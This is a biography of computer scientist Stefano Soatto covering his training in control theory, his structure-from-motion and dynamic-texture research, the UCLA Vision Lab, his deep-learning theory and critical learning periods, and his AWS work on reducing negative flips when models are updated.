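# Stefano Soatto: a professional biography, from Padova and Caltech to UCLA and Amazon Web Services

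## Education and first posts: Padova, Berkeley, Caltech, Harvard and St. Louis

Stefano Soatto is an Italian computer scientist who works on computer vision and machine learning. He joined the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2000 and founded its Vision Lab. In December 2024, when a Caltech engineering magazine interviewed him for ENGenuity's *Alumnus Profile*, he was Vice President of Applied Science and Distinguished Scientist at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and a professor of computer science on leave from UCLA. He trained in control theory, the mathematics of observing and steering systems that change over time, and most of his work before 2000 applies it to images from a moving camera.

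### From classics to control theory

Soatto had a classical schooling in Padova, studying Latin, Greek, history and philosophy. He told ENGenuity that he cycled to school past the houses of Galileo and Palladio, and that Italians grow up feeling that everyone who ever did anything important died centuries ago. He then studied engineering at the University of Padova because he wanted to understand systems and solve problems. Biological systems fascinated him at the time. One of his teachers, Giorgio Picci, specialised in system identification, which means working out a system's equations from measurements of its behaviour.

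He spent the 1990–91 academic year at the University of California, Berkeley, where he got to know Hans Bremermann, a mathematician who had worked with John von Neumann and was modelling how HIV interacts with the immune system. The year put him off biology because, as he remembers it, the work that mattered in practice hardly overlapped with what was intellectually interesting, and he could not see himself spending long days in a wet lab.

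Soatto turned to a different subject after a seminar he happened to attend, where he heard about the doctoral work of Pietro Perona. Perona, another Padova engineer who would later work for Amazon, had written a thesis at Berkeley on finding boundaries in images and was by then a postdoctoral researcher at MIT. Soatto travelled to Cambridge, Massachusetts, to meet him, and the following year he was among Perona's first students at Caltech. He received his Padova degree with highest honours in 1992, a Caltech master's in 1993 and his doctorate in 1996. He said in the interview that he benefited at Caltech mostly from being near the people around him. He credited the place with giving him the thought, which he called silly, that if the person on the next treadmill at the gym could win a Nobel Prize, perhaps he could as well.

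Soatto's doctorate is in control and dynamical systems, and five of the eight members of his examining committee (John Doyle, Manfred Morari, Richard Murray, Joel Burdick and Jerrold Marsden) worked on control, robotics or the geometry of mechanics. The others were Perona, who chaired the committee, and Jean Ponce, both computer vision researchers, and Christof Koch, from neuroscience. Soatto defended his thesis, *A Geometric Framework for Dynamic Vision*, on 17 May 1996. Some biographies mistakenly give the title as "A Geometric Approach".

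Soatto took up a position at the University of Udine in northern Italy before he had finished at Caltech and kept it while he worked in the United States, so his first posts overlap. The Udine dates and the American ranks below come from *Stefano Soatto*, SIAM's speaker biography for an applied mathematics conference.

| Dates | Institution | Position |
|---|---|---|
| until May 1996 | Caltech | doctoral student |
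| 1995–1998 | University of Udine | *ricercatore* (a junior faculty grade), mathematics and computer science |
| 1996–1997 | Harvard University | research associate in applied sciences |
| by June 1998, until 2000 | Washington University in St. Louis | assistant, then associate professor of electrical and biomedical engineering |
| from 2000 | UCLA | faculty member |

At Harvard his mentor was Roger Brockett, a control theorist who had helped bring differential geometry into the study of nonlinear systems. Soatto was in St. Louis by June 1998, when *Optimal structure from motion* (Soatto and Brockett, 1998), a conference paper, gave Washington University as his address. The following year the National Science Foundation awarded him a CAREER grant for young faculty. According to the grant abstract on Academic Tree, a database of academic careers, the project concerned vision as a sensor for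 machines that operate in complex and unknown surroundings.

### States, measurements and moving cameras

A state-space model describes a changing system by its state, a summary of the past that is enough to predict the future. For a train on a straight track, the state can be its position and speed. Anyone who knows these and what the engine is doing can predict where the train will be in a minute, without knowing where it was an hour ago. The model has one rule for how the state changes and another for how the measurements depend on the state. The second rule is necessary because engineers can rarely measure the whole state directly.

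The Kalman filter is the standard tool for estimating a hidden state. It repeatedly predicts the next measurement from its current estimate, compares the prediction with the sensor's reading, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference. Suppose the filter puts the train at 100 m and a sensor reads 104 m. The new estimate is 102 m if the two are equally reliable, but 101 m if the sensor's error has three times the variance of the prediction's. After each correction, the filter can discard the old measurements because the estimate and its uncertainty summarize them.

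In much of his early work, Soatto studied what can and cannot be determined from camera images. No filter can recover information that is missing from its measurements. For example, even a perfect speedometer cannot show where on the track a train started, so control theorists say that the train's position is unobservable from its speed alone. They have tests that settle such questions before anyone builds a filter.

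He applied it to structure from motion, the problem of recovering the shape of a scene and the path of the camera from a sequence of images. In the usual formulation, the scene is a set of points that stay fixed relative to one another, such as the corners of windows and tables, and a tracking program follows their positions from image to image. An ideal camera divides by depth, so a point X metres to the right of the camera's axis, Y metres along the vertical and Z metres ahead appears at (X/Z, Y/Z) in the image. A single image doesn't contain the depth, which can be recovered only from how the points shift as the camera moves.

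### The thesis and the filters

Researchers had worked on this problem for more than two decades, mostly by treating it as static algebra. They matched points in a pair of images, wrote down the equations and solved them. Soatto (1996), in *A geometric framework for dynamic vision*, argued for including time in the problem. He credited Ernst Dickmanns, a German engineer who had used cameras to guide vehicles along freeways, with pioneering this approach, but aimed to assume nothing about the layout of the surroundings. He also left out texture and shading, so motion was the only source of information. He turned the algebraic constraints that others had solved for two images at a time into dynamical models with unknown parameters, which made recovering the scene a problem of system identification, Picci's subject. The title refers to geometry because these parameters lie on curved spaces and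 so cannot take arbitrary values. A direction, for example, is a point on a sphere.

The clearest worked case is a journal article that Soatto had submitted with his adviser in August 1994. Soatto and Perona (1997), in *Recursive 3-D Visual Motion Estimation Using Subspace Constraints*, began with the model that the problem itself suggests. Seen from the camera, every point X of a rigid scene moves according to

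dX/dt = Ω × X + V,

where V is the velocity of translation, Ω the velocity of rotation and × the vector product. The measurements are the image positions (X/Z, Y/Z) plus some noise. One could put everything into the state, the coordinates of all the points as well as the motion, and run a Kalman filter adapted to nonlinear equations. Others had done so.

Soatto and Perona raised three objections to this model. First, a typical scene has a few hundred visible points, so the state is very large. Second, points keep disappearing behind objects or leaving the frame, and each new one enters with a poor first guess of its depth, which disturbs the estimate of the camera's motion. Third, each point connects to the others only through the motion, so the observability of the motion does not depend on how many points are visible, although one would expect more points to help.

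They solved this by removing the points from the state. The velocity of a point's image is the sum of two terms. One is the translation multiplied by the inverse depth 1/Z, and the other depends on the rotation but not on depth. If the direction of the camera's heading is guessed, the equations become linear in the remaining unknowns, which are one inverse depth for each point and three numbers for the rotation. A hundred points supply 200 equations for 103 unknowns, so a wrong guess leaves an error that no choice of depths and rotation can remove. The size of this error depends only on the heading, which takes two angles to describe.

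David Heeger and Allan Jepson had found this constraint a few years earlier and had searched a grid of directions on the sphere for the best heading. Soatto and Perona treated the same constraint as a dynamical model and tracked the heading from frame to frame with a filter whose state has two dimensions, compared with 306 for the full model with a hundred points. A second, simple filter then estimates the rotation, after which the depths can be computed. Points can appear or disappear freely because none of them is in the state. A point that does not fit the common rigid motion, such as a reflection in a window, produces a large prediction error, so the program can reject it. Soatto and Perona tested the method on noisy synthetic sequences and on real indoor and outdoor scenes.

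By then many such filters had been published, each with its own derivation. Soatto and Perona (1998), in *Reducing "Structure from Motion"*, tried to organize them within a single framework. They started from the full model and reduced it, first by separating depth from motion and then by requiring some function of the unknowns to stay constant. Each choice of function produces a different filter. One choice keeps the image of a single point fixed at the centre, as an eye does when it follows an object. Soatto and Perona had already written a separate paper on that case, "Motion from fixation", which is listed among his Caltech publications in Caltech Library's *Soatto, Stefano*. The framework accounted for the existing models and yielded new ones.

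An engineer cannot choose a filter from a common derivation alone. In the second part of the work, Soatto and Perona turned to implementation and experiments. Both parts appeared in September 1998, but the journal had received the first in December 1995, so they belong with Soatto's thesis work.

### What two images cannot settle

A small calculation shows a limit of every filter of this kind. A point 1 m to the right of the camera's axis and 4 m ahead, at (1, 0, 4), has a horizontal image position of 1/4 = 0.25. If the camera moves 0.5 m to the right, the point is at (0.5, 0, 4) relative to the camera, and its image moves to 0.125.

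If every distance is doubled, the point is at (2, 0, 8) and the camera slides 1 m. The first image position is 2/8 = 0.25 and the second is 1/8 = 0.125, the same as before. More points or images would not reveal the scale, because the common factor cancels in every division. This is why film-makers can pass off a miniature as a building. In Soatto and Perona's equations, translation is always multiplied by inverse depth, so doubling the speed and all the depths changes nothing measurable. They therefore estimated only the direction of the translation, and noted that a single object of known size would fix the scale.

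The ambiguity of scale is harmless because everyone knows about it and it leaves shapes intact. Soatto's paper with Brockett deals with a more serious ambiguity, which comes from noise. When the measurements contain errors, no reconstruction fits them perfectly, so one looks for the reconstruction with the smallest total error. An algorithm that searches by making small changes that reduce the error may stop at a reconstruction that no small change can improve, even though a very different one would fit better. It then returns a wrong scene with no sign of trouble.

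Soatto and Brockett gave an iterative algorithm that provably converges, and showed that the points it can converge to depend on the problem rather than on their method. Another descent algorithm minimizing the same error would therefore face the same false minima. They classified these minima geometrically, linked them to effects that psychologists observe in human vision, and worked out when it is possible to jump from one of them to the region around the best answer.

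The expanded version, *Optimal Structure From Motion* (Chiuso, Brockett and Soatto, 2000), has a third author, Alessandro Chiuso. It reduced the many-dimensional error to a function of only two variables whose stationary points exactly match those of the original, so the error can be plotted as a surface and inspected. Two of the false valleys in this surface correspond to well-known visual illusions, which suggests that the human visual system gets stuck in some of the same places. "Optimal" in the title is relative to a chosen measure of error, and the jump to the best valley works only under suitable conditions.

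The 1998 version won the best paper award at CVPR, one of the field's main conferences, held that June in Santa Barbara. Soatto's biographies call it the Siemens Prize with the Outstanding Paper Award. The sources disagree about who won it. The proceedings name Soatto and Brockett, while the Computer Vision Foundation's list of winners adds Chiuso, probably because whoever compiled it copied the names from the journal version.

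A year later Soatto shared a second prize, for work with Yi Ma, Jana Kosecka and Shankar Sastry of Berkeley. The example above assumed that the camera's optics were known. Suppose they are not, as with footage from an unfamiliar camera. If the focal length is f, a point's image lies at fX/Z. With f = 1, the point at (1, 0, 4) gives 0.25 and then 0.125, as above. With f = 2, the point at (1, 0, 8) gives 2 × 1/8 = 0.25 and, after the same slide of 0.5 m, 2 × 0.5/8 = 0.125. This time the scene has stretched in depth only, so a cube would come out as a box twice as deep as it is wide. Knowing exactly how far the camera moved would not reveal the error. It can be detected if the camera also turns in suitable ways, but not if the camera only slides.

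Theorists already knew which camera motions provide enough information to determine the scene, the camera's path and its optics together. In *Euclidean Reconstruction and Reprojection up to Subgroups*, Ma, Soatto and colleagues (1999) pointed out that real image sequences very rarely meet those conditions. The "subgroups" are restricted families of motion in which combining any two members gives another member. For example, two slides make another slide, and a cart on a flat floor stays on the floor however it drives. For every motion that does not meet the conditions, Ma and colleagues gave explicit formulas for what remains ambiguous in the scene, the motion and the calibration. Engineers can use these formulas to avoid estimating quantities that the images do not determine.

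They also characterised the viewpoints from which a faulty reconstruction can still produce a correct new image of the scene. In the stretched example, a virtual camera that slides sideways without turning produces correct images, because the errors in depth and focal length still cancel. If the camera turns to view the cube from the side, the stretch becomes visible.

The paper received the Marr Prize, the best paper award of the International Conference on Computer Vision, in Kerkyra, Greece, in 1999. Inria's *CVPR Best Paper Awards*, which also covers this conference, lists two winning papers that year. The other was Kiriakos Kutulakos and Steven Seitz's paper on their theory of "space carving". Ma, Soatto, Kosecka and Sastry later wrote a textbook together.

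All of this work represents the world as points that move rigidly together. Soatto's group at UCLA soon called this "a deceptive simplification" of the original problem in the project description in *3D Motion and Shape Reconstruction from 2D Images*, since no set of rigid points can account for the leaves of a tree in motion or a silk gown.

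## The UCLA Vision Lab: from moving images to learned representations

Soatto moved from St. Louis to UCLA in 2000 and founded the Vision Lab. The lab kept working on structure from motion, but it stopped trying to reconstruct scenes such as smoke, fire and running water, which led to one of its first results.

### Dynamic textures

In *Dynamic Textures*, Doretto, Chiuso and colleagues argued that images alone have no single true interpretation. A film of the sea at sunset could show a complicated moving surface made of one uniform material, or a flat television screen playing a recording of the sea. Both would produce the same images, so more footage would not reveal which was filmed. The researchers settled for a model that predicts the next images well, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to water.

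Gianfranco Doretto was a doctoral student in the lab. Soatto, Doretto and Wu (2001) had presented a first version at a conference, and Alessandro Chiuso joined them for the journal article of 2003. Chiuso worked on system identification at Padova with Picci, Soatto's old teacher, and had spent the academic year 1998–99 at Washington University, according to Chiuso (2018), in *Curriculum Vitae of Alessandro Chiuso*. Their model is a state-space model of about the simplest kind:

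x(t+1) = A x(t) + v(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + w(t)

Here y(t) is the image at time t, as a long list of pixel brightnesses, and x(t) is the state, a much shorter list. A and C are fixed matrices, and v and w are random noise. The first equation computes the next state from the present one and adds noise. The second turns the state into an image. Each column of C is an image, and the state lists how much of each one to mix in.

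Mixing fixed images can produce motion. If two images show the same stripes, with the second shifted by a quarter of a wavelength, mixing them in the proportions cos θ and sin θ gives the same stripes in an intermediate position. As θ grows, the stripes move across the frame. Two state variables can therefore produce a travelling wave if A rotates them by a constant angle at each step. If A also shrinks the pair a little, the wave fades until the random pushes revive it, and the film never repeats exactly. Twenty state variables allow up to ten such oscillations, each with its own speed and pair of images.

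A singular value decomposition of the frames, a standard matrix calculation, finds the set of images whose mixtures best reproduce them. These images form C, and the mixing weights for each frame are the states. A least-squares fit then finds the A that best predicts each state from the one before, and the errors of this fit set the size of the random pushes. A program can then make new footage of any length by running the equations forward with fresh random numbers. The method fits in fewer than twenty lines of Matlab. Learning from 140 grey frames of 170 × 110 pixels took about 30 seconds on a 1 GHz desktop computer.

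Doretto and colleagues modelled a clip of spiralling water, 120 frames of 85 × 65 pixels, with 20 state variables and used the model to generate 300 frames. The matrix A therefore had only 400 entries, although each frame had 5,525 pixels. An earlier linear model, which predicted each pixel from its neighbours, had failed on this clip because it could not represent rotation. Smoke and steam needed 30 state variables, and a river needed 50. Because each column of C is a full-sized image, the method compressed these short clips by a factor of only about 2.5.

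The model assumes that the statistics of the scene stay the same over time. A talking face breaks this assumption, and the synthetic face had visible artifacts. Some learned models were also unstable and would have produced images that grew brighter without limit, so the researchers corrected them by hand. They suggested that a computer could recognise textures by comparing the models learned from them, but they supported this with a comparison of rivers and steam and left a proper test to others.

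### Live reconstruction and a desert race

Meanwhile, the lab developed a program that computed structure from motion live. Soatto worked on it with Chiuso, Hailin Jin and Paolo Favaro, and the titles of their papers include the phrase "causally integrated over time". A causal method uses only the images received so far. Robots need such a method because, unlike a film editor, they can't wait for the last frame before working out where the camera was in the first.

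The demonstrations used this for augmented reality, which means drawing virtual objects into a live picture of a real scene. Once a program knows where the camera is relative to a table, it can calculate where each corner of a virtual vase falls in the image, dividing by depth as before, and redraw the vase in every frame. Errors are immediately visible because they make the vase slide about on the table. The scale is unknown, but a vase drawn in proportion to the reconstructed table looks right at any size. The group gave live demonstrations on ordinary hardware at CVPR in 2000, the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2001 and the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2002. According to Soatto's biographies, the lab was the first to do so.

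In 2005 the lab took part in a desert race for self-driving vehicles. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, offered $2 million for the vehicle that completed the route fastest within ten hours. Shortly before the start, Abraham (2005) described the origin of the UCLA entry in *Vehicles That Drive Themselves*. Richard Mason had put his $30,000 winnings from the television quiz *Jeopardy!* into a vehicle for the first race, in 2004, and that vehicle covered about five miles. For the second race, his Golem Group teamed up with UCLA's engineering school. Soatto's biographies describe him as co-leading the team with Emilio Frazzoli, a UCLA professor of mechanical engineering, and Amnon Shashua, a founder of the driver-assistance company Mobileye.

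Golem 2 was a pickup truck with five laser scanners and software that ran on one laptop. Mason, Radford and colleagues (2007) explain in *The Golem Group / UCLA Autonomous Ground Vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge* how they arranged the lasers. A nearly horizontal scan picks up narrow objects such as fence posts but cannot distinguish a wall from a gentle uphill slope, because both return a line of echoes, so they added three scanners that swept vertical planes and measured the profile of the ground ahead. The software treated an echo from a horizontal scan as a possible obstacle if it came from ground too steep to drive on or from something standing moderately above the ground. The vision lab's truck avoided obstacles mostly by laser, though Mobileye supplied a camera that looked for the road and the team experimented with a stereo pair from Toshiba.

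In the qualifying event, Golem 2 cleared all 50 gates and all five obstacles in 12 minutes and 19 seconds, and only four teams made faster flawless runs. In the race on 8 October 2005, it reached 47 miles per hour and covered 22 miles (socalTECH, 2005) in just under an hour before a fault in the software's memory management made it crash. Five vehicles finished the race.

### Cameras with motion sensors

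Golem 2 had satellite positioning, but a drone inside a building has to work out its movements without it. A filter that relies on images alone needs an assumption about how the camera will move next. MonoSLAM, a well-known system, treated the camera's unknown accelerations as random noise. Inertial sensors replace that assumption with measurements of how fast the device turns, from a gyroscope, and of its acceleration, from an accelerometer. The accelerometer also provides the scale of the scene, which images lack, because it reads in metres per second squared. Gravity shows which way is down, which images also lack.

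The weakness of inertial sensors is bias, a small offset in the readings that changes slowly. With an offset of just 0.01 m/s², the estimated position is off by ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 m after a minute. Engineers therefore include the biases in the state and use the images to correct them. The usual view was that this model is observable, meaning that with enough varied motion only one trajectory fits the measurements.

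In *Observability, Identifiability and Sensitivity of Vision-Aided Inertial Navigation* (2013), Hernandez, Tsotsos and Soatto showed that this holds only if the biases are exactly constant. Earlier analyses treated bias drift as noise independent of everything else, and set it to zero when testing observability. Real drift is small but not independent, so Hernandez and colleagues treated it as an unknown input and assumed only that it stays below some limit ε. A slow change in a reading can then come from either the motion or the sensor, so more than one trajectory fits the same data.

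Their second result limits the damage. They proved that all the trajectories that fit lie within a bounded set, and worked out its size. For example, one way in which a wrong trajectory can differ from the true one is by a constant rotation R of the device, and this rotation must satisfy

‖I − R‖ ≤ 2ε/m,

where I stands for no rotation and m measures how strongly the device's rate of turning keeps changing. If ε is 0.001 and m is 0.5, the left side cannot exceed 0.004, a fraction of a degree. Livelier motion raises m and shrinks the ambiguity. If the device turns at a steady rate, m falls to zero and the bound becomes useless. Similar bounds cover scale and position. As ε approaches zero, the only things left undetermined are the origin of the map and the compass heading, which neither sensor can measure anyway.

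The theorem is about what the measurements contain, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular filter will find a trajectory inside the set. It also assumes that the tracked points belong to a rigid scene, but in practice most do not. In *Robust Inference for Visual-Inertial Sensor Fusion*, Tsotsos, Chiuso and Soatto (2014) estimated that 60 to 90 per cent of tracked points fit no single rigid motion, because of reflections, occlusions and moving objects. The ideal test for whether to trust a point would average over every possible selection of the other points, but there are too many to compute. They derived workable approximations, and the best one improved an existing system without requiring more computation.

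The paper on observability won the best conference paper award at the 2015 International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) in Seattle (IEEE RAS, *ICRA 2015 Award Recipients Announced*, 2015). In *Structural Foundations of Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Inputs*, Martinelli (2026) credits the paper with taking the field beyond a simple division into observable and unobservable. He also counts it among studies of systems with known inputs, which is hard to reconcile with its treatment of drift. Martinelli himself shows how to rewrite any system with unknown inputs so that a filter doesn't need a model of them. In one application, his method recovers structure and motion, up to scale, from three points and a single-axis gyroscope.

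### Representations and information in the weights

The state of the water texture reduces 5,525 numbers to 20, which are still enough to continue the film. Over the following years, Soatto tried to state in general terms what such a summary should keep. His publications listed in ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, include "Actionable Information in Vision" from 2009 and a 2015 paper with Chiuso whose title includes "Sufficiency, Minimality, Invariance". He then applied these ideas to deep learning with Alessandro Achille, also at UCLA.

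In this theory, a representation is a function of the data that keeps what a task needs and discards the rest. *Analysis of Sufficiency, Minimality and Invariance of Learned Representations*, the abstract of Soatto's lecture for STATS 385, sets out the requirements. A representation is sufficient if it is as informative as the image about the answer to the task. It is minimal if it retains the least information about the image among all sufficient representations. It should also be invariant to nuisances, which are things such as lighting that change the image but not the answer.

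If the task is to tell cats from dogs, the full image is sufficient but far from minimal. If the image leaves no doubt, the word "cat" is both sufficient and minimal, and it does not change with the lighting. However, it is useless for finding out whether the animal is asleep. In a talk summarised in NYU Tandon's *Amazon Computer Scientist Stefano Soatto Disentangles Mysteries of Representation Learning*, Soatto accepted that the theory is of no use until someone specifies the task.

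There is a practical obstacle too. The requirements concern images that the network will meet in future, but training can use only images from the past. Achille and Soatto therefore put the penalty on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training should minimise

prediction loss on the training data + β × information in the weights,

where β sets how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. To see what the second term does, imagine 50,000 training images with labels drawn at random from ten classes. No rule connects images to labels, so a network can fit them only by memorising them, which takes about 50,000 × log₂ 10, or 166,000 bits. Real labels follow patterns, and a network that finds the patterns can store much less. The penalty makes memorising expensive.

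Some researchers objected that a trained network is a fixed set of numbers, and asked in what sense it could contain information. One way to define that information is by how precisely each weight must be stored. A weight needs only a few digits if it can change a good deal without harming the predictions, but many if the slightest change matters.

The main theoretical result, the "Emergence Bound", shows that a network with little information in its weights also passes on little information about each new image through its internal activations, which favours invariance to nuisances. Training can thus encourage invariance in representations of future images by controlling a quantity computable from past data. The theory's definition of information depends on a choice of prior, which leaves a gap in the argument. Shannon's version relates to how well a network generalises, but nobody can compute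 it in practice. The usual training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, reduces a different version, Fisher information. The argument therefore also relies on Achille and Soatto's result that the two are closely coupled in networks trained this way. Soatto told his NYU audience that the deep learning methods of the time were not good at enforcing the properties he wanted.

### Critical learning periods

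The theory describes a network after training. Achille and Soatto next studied the training itself, with Matteo Rovere, a researcher at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital. A child with an untreated cataract may never see well through that eye, even if surgeons remove the cataract later. Biologists call the early window in which such damage occurs a critical period and attribute it to the biochemistry of the brain. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2019, tested whether artificial networks, which have no biochemistry, also have critical periods.

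They trained a standard network to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten kinds of object. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each image from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which removes the fine detail. After a certain number of epochs, or passes through the training data, they switched to sharp images and trained for another 160 epochs. Every network therefore trained on sharp images for as long as one that had never been given blurred images. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final network made many more errors, up to three times as many.

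They then blurred the images for only 40 epochs and varied the starting point. The damage was greatest at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving fast, and late blurring did little or nothing. Other disturbances behaved differently:

| Early disturbance | Lasting effect |
|---|---|
| Blurred images | severe |
| Images replaced by random noise | milder than blur |
| Images turned upside down | almost none |
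| Labels shuffled | almost none |

The second row is surprising because noise contains no information about photographs. Achille and colleagues explain that the network learns nothing from noise, but wrongly learns from blurred images that images have no fine structure. Similarly, kittens reared in the dark suffer less lasting harm than kittens deprived of sight in other ways.

The effect persisted when the learning steps were kept at a constant size, so it cannot be explained only by the usual practice of reducing them over time, which would weaken a late correction. It also appeared in other types of network, with another training method and on handwritten digits, and it was stronger in deeper networks. The paper describes the impairment as permanent however long training continues, but the main experiment shows only that it lasts through 160 epochs of good data.

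The researchers estimated the Fisher information in the networks' weights, which measures how much the output changes when a weight changes slightly. It rose quickly at first and then fell, even though accuracy continued to improve, and the networks' sensitivity to blur followed the same pattern. This correlation suggests, but doesn't prove, that the fall in information ends the critical period. Networks trained on sharp images relied mostly on their middle layers, while those trained on blurred images relied on their upper layers. If the blur ended late, the networks never came to rely on their middle layers as much as those trained on sharp images did. Achille and colleagues warned against taking the resemblance to animals as evidence that such networks are valid models of the brain.

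Later work extended the finding. Aditya Golatkar, Achille and Soatto reported in 2019 that common techniques against overfitting, such as weight decay, have their effect early in training and matter little near the end. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found critical periods in networks whose layers only multiply and add, which rules out any explanation that depends on more complicated units. Other groups have applied critical periods to federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025), a paper about identifying the periods, cites three such studies.

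The finding also complicates fine-tuning, a common practice in which a network trained for one task is adapted to another. Achille, Soatto and others, including Perona, Soatto's former adviser, developed a way to represent tasks as points in a space, where a short distance suggests an easy adaptation. The blurred and sharp versions of a task are close together, but a network trained too long on the blurred version cannot fully learn the sharp one. In a lecture abstract, Soatto therefore distinguishes how close a task is from whether training can reach it. The group's work on selective forgetting also started from the idea of information in the weights.

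### Students, collaborators and honours

Academic Tree lists thirteen doctoral students whom Soatto supervised at UCLA between 2005 and 2015, starting with Doretto, Alessandro Bissacco (2007) and Andrea Vedaldi (2008). Three others, Eagle Jones, Brian Fulkerson and Jason Meltzer, had worked on Golem 2. Jones and Soatto later studied which of its own calibration settings a camera with inertial sensors can determine. Academic Tree relies on its users for entries, and the list omits several people who published with Soatto at UCLA, including Konstantine Tsotsos, Joshua Hernandez and Achille.

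Chiuso has been one of Soatto's most regular collaborators, on subjects including structure from motion and representations. He was a research consultant to UCLA's computer science department in 2011–12 and became a full professor at Padova in 2017. Frazzoli later co-founded nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Soatto wrote the textbook *An Invitation to 3-D Vision* with Ma, Kosecka and Sastry.

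Besides the CAREER award from his years in St. Louis, Soatto received a grant from the Okawa Foundation. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) made him a Fellow in 2013 for "contributions to dynamic visual processes". The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) made him a Fellow in its class of 2022 for his work on the theory and uses of visual geometry and learned visual representations.

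## Amazon Web Services: updating trained models and removing data from them

Soatto went to work for Amazon while he was developing his theory of representations at UCLA, though the exact date is unclear. He was Director of Applied Science at AWS when he gave his NYU talk, which NYU Tandon dates to 5 April without a year. One of his team's projects at AWS began in 2018. He was still a director, and on leave from UCLA, in spring 2020, when Amazon Science's *ICLR* quoted him on the conference of that name. He was a vice president by 19 July 2021, the date of TWIML AI's podcast episode *Evolving AI Systems Gracefully with Stefano Soatto* (2021). By 26 February 2026, when he gave the talk *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* at Princeton, he had moved to AWS Agentic AI, which works on systems built on a language model that use tools to pursue a task over many steps.

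In 2021, his Amazon office was on the Caltech campus. He kept his UCLA professorship and told ENGenuity in 2024, while on leave, that he still advised students.

### Services and colleagues

Soatto's teams built services that other businesses rent instead of training their own models. In 2020 he opened a demonstration at the NeurIPS machine learning conference that featured two of these services. Amazon Rekognition labels the contents of images and video and can, for example, check whether workers are wearing protective equipment. Amazon Textract extracts printed text, handwriting and tables from documents. His teams also worked on speech, language, forecasting, personalisation, and industrial and medical uses. Later they worked on Bedrock, Titan and Q, Amazon's products based on large general-purpose models.

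Several people he knew from academia worked with him there. Perona, his doctoral adviser, joined Amazon in September 2017 on leave from Caltech, according to Amazon Science's *Pietro Perona*. Achille became a Principal Applied Scientist and, like Soatto, now works in AWS Agentic AI, according to Strands Agents' *Alessandro Achille*. Aditya Golatkar, who had studied regularisation with Soatto and Achille at UCLA, later wrote papers with Soatto's Amazon colleagues.

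Soatto often contrasts academic and industrial research. He told ENGenuity that academics follow their curiosity, put much of their effort into framing a question and don't expect quick results, while researchers in industry start with a customer's problem and apply their curiosity to solving it. In 2020, he had told Amazon Science that industry now led academia in defining problems.

His example was few-shot learning, training a classifier on very few images. The standard benchmarks allowed either one training image or five, but customers of Amazon's Custom Labels service might bring ten or a million. His group tried the simplest method that would work for any number, expecting other methods to beat it easily, but it beat every leading algorithm. Soatto concluded that researchers were evaluating few-shot learning badly. He did not recommend the method as a solution.

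### Why customers wanted the old Textract back

In his favourite example, the second version of Textract made 30 per cent fewer errors than the first, but customers complained and asked for the old model back.

Suppose that two models each misread 10 of 100 invoices, and that 7 of the 10 are the same for both. Both models are 90 per cent accurate, but switching from one to the other fixes 3 errors and introduces 3 new ones. These changes don't cancel out, because a customer who has used the old model for years knows which invoices it misreads, and checks those by hand or has written a program to correct them. Nobody checks the 3 invoices that the new model gets wrong, because the old model always read them correctly, so the new errors go into the accounts.

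A better model can cause the same trouble. If the new model misreads only 7 invoices, 5 of them may be invoices the old model also misread, and 2 may be invoices it read correctly. There are 30 per cent fewer errors overall, but the service has become worse for a business whose invoices mostly resemble those 2.

Soatto had told a similar story to ZDNet in *Amazon AWS's AI team seeks the profound in the industrial* (2021). In that version, the work began in 2018, and the customers who complained were using a model from four years earlier. Amazon did not announce Textract until November 2018, so he was probably describing more than one complaint.

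### Positive-congruent training

His team used the term "negative flip" for an error that a new model makes on a case the old model got right. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues measured how common these errors are by comparing two networks of the same design, trained on the same ImageNet photographs but from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3 per cent accurate, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of the test images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one network with the other would produce negative flips on 5.2 per cent of images, with no gain in accuracy.

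Soatto told ENGenuity that two such models make mostly different mistakes. These figures show less disagreement than that. Each copy was wrong on 21.7 per cent of images, and only about a quarter of those errors were new. Even replacing AlexNet, a network from 2012, with a far more accurate one produced negative flips on 3 per cent of images.

Positive-congruent training aims to reduce the overall error and the negative flips together. The simplest idea is to give extra weight to training images that the old model got right, but this hardly helped. Yan and colleagues instead adapted distillation, a technique in which a new model learns to imitate an old one's outputs. Ordinary distillation also passes on the old model's mistakes. Their version, "focal distillation", minimises

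prediction loss + the sum over training images of (α + β × c) × distance between the two models' outputs,

where c is 1 if the old model got the image right and 0 if it did not. With α = 1 and β = 5, the settings they preferred, imitation counts six times as much on images that the old model got right.

They tested the methods by training a small network twice on ImageNet. The old model's error was 30.24 per cent in every row of the table except the last, where it was 26.07 per cent.

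| Training of the new model | Error (%) | Negative flips (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No special treatment | 30.29 | 6.44 |
| Extra weight on images the old model got right | 29.34 | 5.72 |
| Imitation only on those images | 31.52 | 5.25 |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.12 | 3.90 |
| Focal distillation | 30.47 | 2.35 |
| Old and new models each an average of 16 networks | 25.98 | 1.70 |

Focal distillation removed almost two thirds of the negative flips and raised the error by only 0.18 points. The third row is surprising, because a customer would seem to want the new model to imitate the old one only where it was right. Yan and colleagues explain that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the images before it can avoid negative flips. With too much emphasis (β = 20), both the error and the negative flips were higher than with no treatment. Averaging 16 networks worked best,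 but running all 16 on every image is too expensive for a large service.

Focal distillation reduces accuracy more when the new model is supposed to be a real improvement. In one test, the old model was small and had learned from half of the data, while the new one was larger and used all of it. The upgrade cut the error from 35.3 to 23.8 per cent without focal distillation, but only to 27.9 per cent with it, so about a third of the improvement was lost. Focal distillation reduced negative flips from 3.56 to 2.44 per cent. When the new model had to learn 500 additional categories, the method reduced negative flips only from about 8 per cent to a little over 7.

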